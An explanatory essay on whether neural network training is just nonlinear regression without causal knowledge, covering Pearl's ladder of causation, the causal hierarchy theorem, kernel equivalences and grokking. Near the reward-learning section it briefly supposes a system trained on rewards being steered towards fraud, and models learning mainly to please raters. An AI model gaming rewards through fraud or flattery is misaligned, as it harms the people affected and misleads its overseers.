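# Is neural network training just nonlinear regression, without knowledge of cause and effect?

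## The claim and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces numbers as output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. A training program, rather than an engineer, adjusts the weights to make the network's outputs match recorded examples as closely as possible. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use networks trained this way.

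Training a neural network is very similar to fitting a curve to data, as statisticians do. Some researchers conclude that a network can learn only which things occur together, not which cause which. The best known of them is Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2011. If they are right, a network's predictions may fail as soon as somebody acts on them or circumstances change.

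Training a neural network closely resembles curve fitting. Suppose a statistician has the floor areas and sale prices of a thousand houses and fits a line, price = a + b × area, by choosing the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the recorded prices. This is regression, and the line estimates the average price at each floor area. If a straight line fits badly, the statistician can fit a curve instead, which is nonlinear regression.

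A neural network is an extremely flexible curve built from layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). The results are the inputs to the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs some examples through the network and computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the recorded answers. It works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats these steps many thousands of times, and none of them refers to cause and effect. For a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, the examples are passages of text and the recorded answer is the word that came next.

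### Observing and intervening

Pearl likes to use a barometer to illustrate the missing knowledge of cause and effect. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he pointed out that algebra is symmetric. An equation linking the barometer to the storm can be read in either direction, so it can't express that the weather moves the needle and not the other way around.

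In an invented example, a household records whether its barometer reads low or high each morning and whether there was a storm each evening. Nobody records the air pressure itself, which is low on 30% of days. The barometer reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Storms occur on 80% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days. The notebook will then show a storm on about 65% of days with a low reading and about 8% of days with a high one. These two figures are the regression function, written E[Y|X], which gives the average outcome for each value of the inputs or, for categories such as storm and no storm, the probability of each category. A network trained on the notebook would learn roughly these figures, which make good forecasts.

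Now suppose somebody pushes the needle to low every morning. Storms still come on 27.5% of days. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside rather than observing that it has that value. Pearl writes this as do(X=x). P(storm | needle = low) is 65%, while P(storm | do(needle = low)) is 27.5%. They differ because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Air pressure is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. The notebook holds observational data, meaning data recorded without anyone setting the variables. We can't tell from these data alone whether there is a confounder, because the entries could be the same if the needle did cause storms.

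What the notebook lacks, a structural causal model supplies. This is a set of equations saying how each variable is produced from its causes and from chance:

- pressure = f(U₁)
- needle = g(pressure, U₂)
- storm = h(pressure, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything outside the model, such as a sticky hinge in the barometer. Each equation works in one direction only, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left. To represent the finger on the needle, we replace the needle's equation with needle = low and leave the other two alone. The functions are deterministic, and all the uncertainty comes from the U terms. In a 2024 podcast episode, *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, Pearl told Molak that moving to such functions around 1991 had been a "trauma" after two decades of work on probabilities. A causal graph is a picture of part of the same information, with an arrow from each direct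 cause to its effect: needle ← pressure → storm.

The equations can also be used to evaluate a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Yesterday the needle read low and a storm came. The storm would definitely still have come if somebody had held the needle at high, because the needle does not appear in the equation for storms and yesterday's pressure would have been the same. For an arbitrary day on which somebody holds the needle, the best available estimate of the chance of a storm is still 27.5%.

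Pearl arranges the three kinds of question as a ladder of causation. *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with Mackenzie for general readers, devotes its opening chapter to the ladder.

| Level | Question about the barometer | Answer | What such questions need in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The needle reads low. How likely is a storm? | 65% | Observational data |
| Intervention | Someone pushes the needle to low. How likely is a storm? | 27.5% | An experiment, or observational data together with causal assumptions |
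| Counterfactual | A storm followed yesterday's low reading. Would it have come with the needle held at high? | Yes | The structural equations and the facts of the case |

Pearl's criticism of neural networks relies on a theorem that information at a lower level is not, in general, enough to answer questions at a higher one.

### Pearl's argument from 2018 to 2026

Pearl is known for Bayesian networks, a method he developed in the 1980s that let a computer work out, for instance, that malaria is the most likely explanation of a fever in a patient back from Africa. By 2018 he thought the field had spent too long on problems of that sort. He told Quanta Magazine that machine learning works in a diagnostic mode, labelling a picture "cat" or "tiger" and predicting what comes next. However skilfully a program handles the data, he said, the result is still curve fitting, "albeit complex and nontrivial".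 He said that working out what would happen if a government banned cigarettes requires a causal model, and he called this a mathematical fact rather than an opinion. He was still very impressed by the results, he said, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. His doubts were about what should come next, and he gave the example of a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and answer an open question.

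The mathematical fact is narrower than the conclusion Pearl drew from it. It concerns what one can establish from observational data, so it applies to a trained network only if the network learned only from such data. In 2018 few people would have thought to question that assumption.

Three years later, Pearl's emphasis had shifted to research strategy. *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (Pearl, 2021) criticizes radical empiricism, the doctrine that all knowledge comes from data, and gives three reasons for combining data with models that people have built. The first is speed. Evolution got from simple organisms to Einstein by trial and error, but a society facing a new epidemic has sparse, unreliable data and must act quickly, using what it already knows about how infections spread. Second, a machine has to store knowledge in some definite form, and only some forms let it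 answer questions about interventions. Third, people think in terms of cause and effect, so a machine has to express its conclusions in those terms to be useful to them. Pearl allowed that radical empiricism might be a valid description of evolution but called it a bad plan for research.

The stronger claim persisted, though. In a January 2023 blog post, *Causal Inference (CI)*, Pearl (2023) asked whether the data-fitting methods of deep learning could ever acquire causal reasoning, and said he had already answered no.

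By September, Pearl had partly changed his mind. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview for the magazine of the American Statistical Association, his co-author Mackenzie (2023) asked him about ChatGPT and GPT-4. Pearl had tried a puzzle from their book in which a captain signals, two riflemen fire, and a prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. He would not, because the second rifleman's bullet was enough to kill him. ChatGPT first remarked on the dangers of shooting people. After some coaching, it gave an answer that Pearl graded A+ and that included "overdetermination", the philosophers' term for an effect with more than one sufficient cause.

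Pearl explained that he had overlooked the nature of the data. People who understand causes wrote the text on which such systems train, so it can already contain causal information, including reports of interventions and counterfactuals. He told Mackenzie that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text". A network trained on records of actual firing squads would still face these restrictions. The theorem remains true, but Pearl no longer assumes that it applies to language models.

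He made a smaller concession about reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and has its weights adjusted to favour the actions that were rewarded. Because the program's actions are interventions, Pearl put the method at "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder. A chess program can discover by playing that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. In Pearl's view, it cannot infer anything from this about a third move it has never tried, or work out the effect of combining two actions it has only tried separately.

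Pearl still maintained that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own into which new knowledge could fit. If it were given a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure as the firing squad, he said, the coaching would have to start again from nothing. That is a prediction about behaviour, and the interview offers little support for it beyond Pearl's own sessions with a 2023 chatbot. Those sessions are hard to interpret as evidence for or against the system. Pearl told Molak that he had to keep restating assumptions that already followed from the story, which counts against the system, but he knew the right answer and prompted until it appeared, so he may also have supplied some of the reasoning.

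He has kept both halves of this position in later statements. He told Molak that language models are "not tied or constrained by the ladder of causation", because they copy causal models from the people who wrote their training text. He called the resulting mixture of models a salad and admitted that he did not know how it works. In an undated interview, causaLens' *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI*, he also conceded that a list of every causal question and its answer could replace a causal model, if anyone could compile it, and that a network might one day approximate such a list. A causal model is then a compact way to generate the answers without storing them all. He also endorsed, without reservation, using networks to estimate probabilities from data once a causal analysis has determined which ones are needed.

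The most recent of these conversations was *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (January 2026), an episode of the writer Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense. Pearl said there that language models face mathematical limits "not crossable by scaling up", that is, by adding data and computing power. In his example of medical treatment, a language model takes in what doctors have written about hospital records rather than the raw records, and the doctors already understand the disease. When Harris asked whether one could add the raw data, Pearl answered that the ladder would then apply. So by 2026 he was claiming that models cannot discover causes from raw observations, but no longer that they cannot answer causal questions.

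The simpler version still circulates. In November 2026, the technology site TechRadar ran a quotation of the day from Pearl, who said that deep learning has produced machines with impressive abilities "but no intelligence" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *QOTD*).

### A restatement and a rebuttal

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the statistician Ernest Fokoué makes the most sweeping recent version of the criticism, describing current AI systems as "sophisticated correlation machines". He argues that any system that learns only from observational data, which he says includes virtually all current language models, is provably confined to the level of association. In his view, a model that seems to reason about causes must be drawing on regularities in its training data and not on causal understanding. Pearl withdrew this same step in 2023. Fokoué treats text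 as observational data like any other and does not discuss the possibility that it reports the results of experiments.

His paper is more useful on what happens when conditions change. Fokoué simulates a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. Each artificial example has a shape, which determines its label up to some noise, and a colour, which has no influence on the label. The colour agrees with the label with probability p in the training data and 1 − p in the test data. With p at 0.98, a model fitted in the ordinary way reaches almost 99% accuracy in training but about 14% in the test, far worse than guessing. A model that uses only the shape stays near 85% in both. The association between colour and label is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not when conditions change. Researchers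 call it a shortcut when a model relies on such a correlation to make its predictions.

A procedure that minimises prediction error should rely on colour here, because colour was right 98% of the time in training and shape only 85%. The simulation therefore shows that a correct regression can still predict disastrously. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because Fokoué built the reversal into the test. He also attributes language models' confident falsehoods to the same lack of causal knowledge, but none of his demonstrations involves a pretrained model.

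The philosophers Wu and Yu (2025) draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same systems. In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, they argue that GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI. Pearl had said that a program working with associations could not get beyond the lowest level of his ladder of causation. GPT-4 has no built-in machinery for causal inference, yet it answers questions about interventions and counterfactuals, often well. Wu and Yu think Pearl considered only causal reasoning from data and overlooked causal reasoning from knowledge, which a person does after reading a textbook.

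Yet Wu and Yu maintain that language models are still fitting curves. They write that displaying a causal ability is different from having it, and they compare the models to the man in John Searle's thought experiment who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. They regard structural causal models as useful as ever, and suggest that language models could help by proposing candidate graphs. They also leave open the more radical possibility that causal inference is just a very abstract kind of pattern recognition, in which case the contrast between causal inference and curve fitting would disappear.

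Their claim that both stages of ChatGPT's training teach only correlations looks weak. The first stage they describe is pre-training on a huge body of text. In the second, fine-tuning, people rate the system's answers and its weights shift towards the answers that scored well. A system that produces an answer and then receives a score for it is acting and seeing the result, which is why Pearl placed reinforcement learning close to the second level. But acting in this way can mainly teach the system which answers please the raters.

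### Four claims in one

Wu and Yu can call Pearl refuted and still agree with him that language models fit curves, because the criticism bundles together several claims:

1. Training a neural network is regression.
2. Regression on observational data yields no causal knowledge.
3. Trained networks therefore hold only correlations.
4. Their outputs therefore cannot be trusted beyond the conditions in which they were trained.

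Each part of the claim can be true or false separately, although the two uses of "therefore" present the parts as a chain. Whether training is regression depends on what the training program minimises, and the answer may differ between pre-training on text and learning from rewards. What observational data can establish about causes is a mathematical question whose answer doesn't depend on neural networks. Even if that answer is "nothing, without further assumptions", it doesn't follow that a given network holds only correlations. Its training data may include experimental findings or the outcomes of its own actions, so finding out what the network holds requires testing it.

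Whether a forecast can be trusted after conditions change is a separate question from whether the forecaster understands causes. If the household with the barometer moves to a calmer region, where pressure is low on 10% of days instead of 30% and everything else works as before, a storm follows 42.5% of low readings instead of 65%, even though nobody has moved the needle. A neighbour who had recorded air pressure itself would have found storms on 80% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days, and both figures would still be right after the move. The neighbour may know nothing about causes. The forecasts still work because the neighbour happened to record the cause of storms, and because the move didn't change the link between pressure and storms. If storms formed in some other way in the new region, even a meteorologist with a perfect causal model of the old region would get the forecast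 wrong.

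## What the training objective makes a network estimate

Most training uses squared error as the loss when the answer is a number and cross-entropy when it is a category. We can check whether this is regression with a few lines of algebra, by finding the output that would minimize the average loss if the network could represent any function and had unlimited data.

### Squared error

Write m(x) for the regression function E[Y|X=x] and f(x) for the network's output. The network's error on one example splits into two parts:

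Y − f(X) = (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − f(X))

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(Y − m(X))(m(X) − f(X)). At any given value of X the second bracket is a constant and the first averages to zero, because m(X) is by definition the average of Y at that value. The cross term therefore vanishes on average, which leaves

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

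The first term on the right is noise, the scatter of outcomes around their own average, and no choice of f changes it. The second is the average squared distance between the network and the regression function, so the only way to reduce the loss is to bring the network closer to that function.

In the barometer example, a storm counts as 1 and a dry evening as 0. After a low reading, the regression function is 0.65 and the noise term is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23, which is the average loss of a network that outputs 0.65. A network that outputs 0.275, the right answer for a day on which somebody holds the needle at low, has an average loss of about 0.37, so training on the notebook would push the network away from that answer.

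### Cross-entropy and the next word

For categories, the network outputs a probability q for each possible answer, and the loss is −log q for the answer that occurred. Let p be the true probability of each answer given the input. Since −log q = −log p + log(p/q), the average loss again splits in two:

average of −log q = entropy of p + KL divergence of q from p

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome remains to someone who knows p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q), is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. After a low barometer reading, the entropy is 0.647, using natural logarithms. A 65% forecast has that same average loss, a 50% forecast has 0.693, and an overconfident 90% forecast has 0.874.

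A statistician would arrive at the same two losses by choosing the model that makes the recorded data most probable. Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this approach gives squared error if the noise follows a bell curve and cross-entropy if the outcome is a category.

Language models use cross-entropy. Their last layer is multinomial logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a list of features into a probability for each of several outcomes. Suppose the text so far is "The barometer fell, and by evening there was a", and only three words could come next. The earlier layers have turned the text into two features, with values 2 and 1. (Real models have thousands of features and a vocabulary of words and pieces of words.) Each candidate word has its own weight for each feature. To score a word, the model multiplies each feature by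 the word's weight for it and adds the results.

| Next word | Weights | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| storm | 1, 0.5 | 2.5 | 82% |
| picnic | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 11% |
| rainbow | 0.5, −1 | 0 | 7% |

The network converts the scores to probabilities using softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20, if the recorded word was "storm", and 2.20 if it was "picnic".

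Suppose the recorded word was "storm". The training program subtracts each probability from 1 for the recorded word and from 0 for the others, which gives residuals of +0.18 for "storm", −0.11 for "picnic" and −0.07 for "rainbow". It then changes each word's weights by a small multiple of that word's residual times the features. Fitting a multinomial logistic regression by gradient descent makes the same change.

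A textbook logistic regression uses fixed features that somebody has measured, whereas a network learns its features during training. The program also passes the residuals back through the earlier layers and adjusts the weights that produce the features. Carnegie Mellon University's *Neural Networks* (2022), a set of lecture notes that introduces networks through logistic regression, describes training as in some sense discovering new features. It adds that these are hard to interpret individually because the network spreads information across many units.

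Both derivations concern averages over every possible case, while a training program has only a finite sample. A large collection of text contains the words "there was a" many times, with many continuations, so a network can learn their frequencies. The collection usually contains any particular 500-word passage only once, and a network minimizes its loss on that passage by giving a probability of 1 to the word that followed. Infinitely many functions do this for every passage in the collection but disagree about passages outside it. The function the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning a learning method's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

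### Polynomials and kernels

Some researchers make the stronger claim that networks are equivalent to a particular, older kind of regression. That would be useful if true, because statisticians know a lot about how the older methods behave.

*Polynomial Regression As an Alternative to Neural Nets* (Cheng, Khomtchouk and colleagues, 2018) argues that networks are essentially polynomial regression, which fits a curve made of powers and products of the inputs. If every unit in a network squares its weighted sum, the first layer produces quadratic expressions in the inputs, the second produces fourth-degree ones, and so on. Practical networks use other nonlinear functions, but a polynomial can closely approximate any continuous function over a limited range, so the argument still holds approximately.

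The argument shows that a polynomial could imitate a trained network, not that fitting a polynomial to the same data would produce the same function. The lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University point out that sums of sines and cosines can also approximate any smooth function, so by the same reasoning a network would essentially be a sum of waves. Polynomials and networks also behave differently beyond the range of the data. A quadratic curve gets steeper and steeper, while a network whose units replace negative numbers with zero eventually continues in straight lines.

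Cheng and colleagues themselves call the correspondence "loose", but they also compared polynomial regression with neural networks on real data. Polynomials usually did at least as well. They predicted the incomes of Silicon Valley programmers and engineers with an average error of about $24,600, compared with $26,800 for the best network. But the datasets were mostly tables of modest size, and some of the networks were tiny. A network with two layers of five units each recognised 45% of letters, while a polynomial recognised 90%. On a dataset about forest cover, the network did slightly better, and a second-degree polynomial in the 54 inputs was too big for the software. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, and a second-degree polynomial in them would have more than 11 billion terms.

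A much more exact equivalence holds between extremely wide networks, which have a huge number of units in each layer, and kernel regression. Kernel regression measures how similar a new input is to each training example, using a formula called the kernel, and predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of those similarities. In the standard version, the kernel is fixed before any data is used.

When a network has enough units, tiny changes to all the weights can together change the output a lot, so no single weight has to move far from its random starting value. For small movements the output is almost a linear function of the weights:

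f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ stands for all the weights, θ₀ for their starting values, and ∇f for a list of how strongly the output responds to each weight. This is linear regression with the entries of ∇f as its features. Two inputs count as similar if the same changes to the weights affect the outputs for both, which gives the kernel

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proved that this kernel stays constant during training as the network's width goes to infinity. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) then proved that a sufficiently wide finite network, fully trained on squared error, makes essentially the same predictions as kernel regression. For such networks, training is literally regression, specifically kernel regression.

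But few practical networks are like this. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the training error of very wide two-layer networks shrinks exponentially. For 16 training examples, the proof requires at least 2.5 quadrillion units. Smaller networks might behave the same way, since the proof shows only that this width is sufficient, but Zhu describes the result's practical reach as narrow. The kernel that Arora and colleagues computed for an infinitely wide image network correctly classified 77% of the photographs in a standard test, about 6 percentage points fewer than a comparable network of ordinary size.

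Such gaps probably arise because ordinary networks change their features as they train. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), practical networks often operate far from the infinite-width limit, and their internal representations adapt to the task, which can greatly reduce the number of examples they need. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel doesn't adapt to the task, though there is some dispute over terms. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features that evolve during training even in infinitely wide networks.

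Wilson's view is more moderate than either claim of equivalence. Networks with far more weights than training examples can fit random noise perfectly and still predict well on real data, which many people regard as mysterious. He gets the same behaviour from a polynomial of degree 150 by adding a penalty that is heavier for higher powers. The polynomial can represent almost any curve, but the penalty favours a simple one when it fits the data.

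Wilson thinks learned features largely set networks apart. Most regression methods compute a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, w · φ(x). A network computes w · φ(x, v), and training sets v as well as w. His example is predicting the angle at which a face is turned. Two photographs of different people at the same angle may have very little in common pixel by pixel, but a network can learn features that place them close together. It can then predict an angle of 60 degrees after training only on angles far from 60. He adds that other methods can learn features too, including some kinds of kernel regression.

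### Function approximators and rewards

Zack M. Davis's satirical blog post *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* presents an extreme version of the deflationary view. Davis uses the phrase in the title throughout in place of "deep neural networks". The satire is aimed at words such as "training", which suggest a wild animal that may turn on its masters. Davis thinks such words lead people to expect that a network will contain the objective its makers used. But a straight line fitted by least squares contains no representation of squared error. Davis concedes that functions are general enough that one could implement an agent.

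The post also covers reinforcement learning, where training is harder to describe as regression. An older method for playing simple games kept a table of the expected future score for every combination of situation and action. This cannot work for an Atari game such as Pong, where the exact position and speed of the ball almost never recur, so a network that estimates the score replaced the table. AlphaZero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo, used a network with two outputs. One was trained with cross-entropy to match the moves that a search procedure had chosen, and the other was trained with squared error to predict who would win.

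Each of these steps is a regression. In ordinary regression, though, the data exist before anyone fits a curve to them. AlphaZero's data came from games it played against itself, and those games changed as the network improved, so the steps had no fixed E[Y|X] to approach.

The same thing happens when a language model learns from rewards. In the simplest version, the training program makes the usual cross-entropy update towards each answer the model produces, multiplied by that answer's score. If every answer scored 1, the average update would be zero, because the model already fits its own output perfectly.

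Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.5, and the model is right 30% of the time. Refitting the model to its own answers, weighted by score, raises this to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. Repeating the process with new answers from the refitted model raises it to 63%, then 77%, and it eventually approaches 100%. An ordinary regression on the original answers would have stayed at 30%. The rewards may also differ from what the designers wanted. Davis imagines a system that learns which actions increase the balance of a bank account. If fraud increases it, an accurate regression will steer the system towards fraud.

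One reader replied that the phrase "function approximator" leaves out how a network computes its function. Two programs can give the same output for every input, one by looking up the answer in a table and the other by calculating it. Both would have the same loss, so finding out which one a network resembles requires looking inside it.

### A network that learned to add

The best-studied example is a network that adds two numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, written (a + b) mod 113. The count starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 50 comes after 49. Simple correlations between one number and the answer don't help, because for any given first number, every answer is equally common in the full table of sums.

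In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but almost all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

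By examining the weights, the team worked out how the final network finds the answer:

1. It turns a and b into points on a circle, represented by the sine and cosine of an angle proportional to each number.
2. It combines them with the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and the matching identity for sines, to get the point for a + b.
3. It gives each candidate answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The score is highest when c is the correct answer.
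4. It adds up the scores for five different values of w.

The last step matters because a single wave doesn't separate the right answer well from some of the wrong ones. If the numbers wrap around the circle once, the right answer scores 1 and the candidates next to it score 0.998. The network used waves that wrap around 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. With equal weight on each, the right answer scores 5 and the candidates next to it score about −2.

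Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Performance got noticeably worse when they removed any one of the five waves, and slightly better when they removed everything except the five waves, which would be unlikely if the network relied on some other method. They also found that the network first memorised the training pairs, then slowly learned the trigonometric method while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low, and finally lost the memorised answers.

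Throughout this time, the network's accuracy on the training pairs was 100%. Weight decay, a routine part of training that keeps shrinking all the weights towards zero, favoured the trigonometric method because that method needs smaller weights than a memorised table does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never got beyond memorising. Weight decay was thus part of the network's inductive bias, and prediction error on the training pairs could not alone have determined which method it learned.

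Later work has confirmed the main finding and simplified the explanation. Some researchers had reported that certain networks use a different method, nicknamed the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of trained circuits and concluded that the two methods are the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found a common scheme in transformers and simpler networks of up to four layers. In this scheme, each wave narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct one.

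*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the waves in a two-layer network come from. Several frequencies compete within each unit, and the random starting weights largely determine which one dominates. Each unit is unreliable on its own, but the errors cancel out when the network adds up the units' outputs. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore give the same answers using different waves.

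Modular addition is an unusually favourable case because it has a short, exact rule and no noise, and the training data contain no misleading pattern that would be easier to learn. Similar wave-like features appear in large language models doing arithmetic, according to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), but this is little evidence of what networks learn from photographs or medical records. The example does show that a network trained to reduce prediction error can contain more than a summary of its training examples.

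The type of regression also affects how much data is needed. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that kernel regression with a fixed kernel that treats all the symbols alike cannot learn modular addition without training on at least a constant fraction of the possible pairs, however large the modulus. Networks that adapt their features can learn it from a fraction that shrinks as the modulus grows.

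Kernel regression can also learn the task if its kernel is allowed to adapt. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, fitted a kernel regression exactly, measured which combinations of inputs most affected its predictions, rescaled the inputs to emphasise those, and repeated the process, all without a neural network or gradient descent. The training error was zero in every round. On a clock with 61 hours, the method got almost every unseen sum wrong for about the first eight rounds. A few rounds later it got them all right, apparently by the same trigonometric method that the networks use. Every round was regression, including those in which the fitted function was useless for any sum it had not already seen.

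## What observational data cannot determine

Suppose a sealed panel has two lamps, and an observer writes down once a minute which of them are on. Call the left lamp X and the right lamp Y, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The left lamp is on half the time. The right lamp is on in 80% of the minutes when the left is on, and in 20% of the minutes when the left is off. The observer can't see the wiring, and at least three kinds of wiring would produce the same notes:

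- **Left controls right.** A coin toss inside the panel sets the left lamp. The right lamp copies the left one but does the opposite 20% of the time.
- **A hidden coin controls both.** The left lamp always follows the coin. The right lamp follows the coin too, but does the opposite 20% of the time.
- **Right controls left.** The coin toss sets the right lamp, and the left lamp copies it with the same 20% error.

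Now suppose somebody forces the left lamp on from outside.

| Wiring | Chance that the right lamp is on when the left happens to be on | Chance that the right lamp is on when somebody forces the left on |
|---|---|---|
| Left controls right | 80% | 80% |
| A hidden coin controls both | 80% | 50% |
| Right controls left | 80% | 50% |

A perfectly trained network that predicts the right lamp from the left would output 0.8 and 0.2 whatever the wiring. Its average cross-entropy loss would be 0.50 in all three cases, the lowest possible. A bigger network, another decade of notes, or a test on notes held back from training wouldn't reveal the wiring. In the modular addition experiments, testing on unseen sums showed which networks had merely memorised the table, but here all three wirings give every possible note the same probability.

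The notes do limit P(Y=1|do(X=1)), the probability that the right lamp would be on if the left lamp were forced on, to between 0.4 and 0.9. Forcing the left lamp on would change nothing in the minutes when it is already on. Both lamps are on in 40% of minutes, so the probability is at least 0.4. The left lamp is on and the right lamp is off in another 10%, so the probability is at most 0.9. The range can't be narrowed further because the notes don't show whether forcing the left lamp on would leave the right lamp on or off in the remaining 50% of minutes, when the left lamp is off.

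### The causal hierarchy theorem

The result behind Pearl's criticism of neural networks generalizes this example. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) considers every structural causal model of a given set of variables in which each variable has finitely many values and the causes don't run in a loop. Two models agree at a level of the ladder if every question at that level has the same answer in both. A higher level collapses to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. If intervention collapsed to association, we could read off the effects of actions from any causal model that fitted the observations.

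The causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels almost never collapse, meaning that the models for which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero. For comparison, a number picked at random between 0 and 1, with unlimited decimal places, could be exactly 0.5, but the probability of that is zero, so the set containing only 0.5 has measure zero. A long list of such numbers can describe a causal model, and a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one with a collapse.

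Real mechanisms need not be random draws, so it matters where the exceptions are. They all occur in the step from intervention to counterfactual. For instance, if one lamp copies another without error, experiments settle every counterfactual about the pair. But observations alone never settle every question about interventions. If some variable in the true model affects another, the observations fit a rival model equally well, one in which a single hidden cause sets all the variables and none affects any other, as in the panel with the hidden coin. If no variable affects another, a rival model can add an effect that leaves no trace in the observations.

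Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of an effect that is invisible in observational data. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. The treatment may do nothing, but the records would look the same if a quarter of all patients died untreated but would have recovered with treatment. In that case, treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

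A randomised trial would distinguish these two possibilities, but it cannot always determine what would have happened to a particular patient without the treatment. Suppose half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, and the rest die. The treatment could have no effect on anyone, or it could save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took it and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second.

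The argument about drawing models at random also has a version that doesn't involve probability. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning a set that is negligible in a topological rather than probabilistic sense.

### Why a more powerful network doesn't help

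Neural networks can approximate any function if they are large enough, but that does not enable them to learn the true causal model from observations alone. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves this for neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose equations are neural networks and whose U terms are random numbers between 0 and 1. For any structural causal model of variables with finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three levels. But the hierarchy theorem still holds, so for almost every true model, other neural causal models reproduce the observations perfectly and are wrong about interventions.

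These results are compatible because a network that can represent the right model can also represent wrong ones. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't work out what they are, however many pairs they can write down. Making a network more flexible adds candidate models without giving any reason to choose between them.

Xia and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study of diet and blood pressure. Of every 256 people, 144 eat a lot of vegetables. High blood pressure affects 54 of those 144 and 78 of the other 112. The team built four neural causal models that reproduce these figures exactly. The table compares their predictions of what would happen if a diet were imposed on the whole population with those of the true model that generated the data.

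| Model | High blood pressure if everyone eats many vegetables | High blood pressure if everyone eats few | Apparent effect of vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confounder | 37.5% | 69.6% | Large benefit |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 51.6% | 51.6% | None |
| Confounder, chosen to give the highest figure for vegetables | 64.8% | 30.5% | Harm |
| Confounder, chosen to give the lowest figure for vegetables | 21.1% | 30.5% | Benefit |
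| True model | 46.9% | 65.6% | Benefit |

All four models have the same loss on the data. The starting weights and the inductive bias would determine which one gradient descent finds. A bias towards simple functions might happen to favour the true model, but the observations couldn't confirm that it had.

An ordinary network that predicts blood pressure from diet outputs 37.5% for people who eat many vegetables. Anyone who reads that figure as the result of changing people's diets is assuming that there is no confounder and that blood pressure doesn't affect diet.

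### When regression gives a causal effect

A causal quantity is identifiable if every model that fits the data and satisfies the stated assumptions gives the same value for it. The effect of diet is not identifiable from the figures above. But some assumptions make an effect identifiable, and then an ordinary regression can estimate it.

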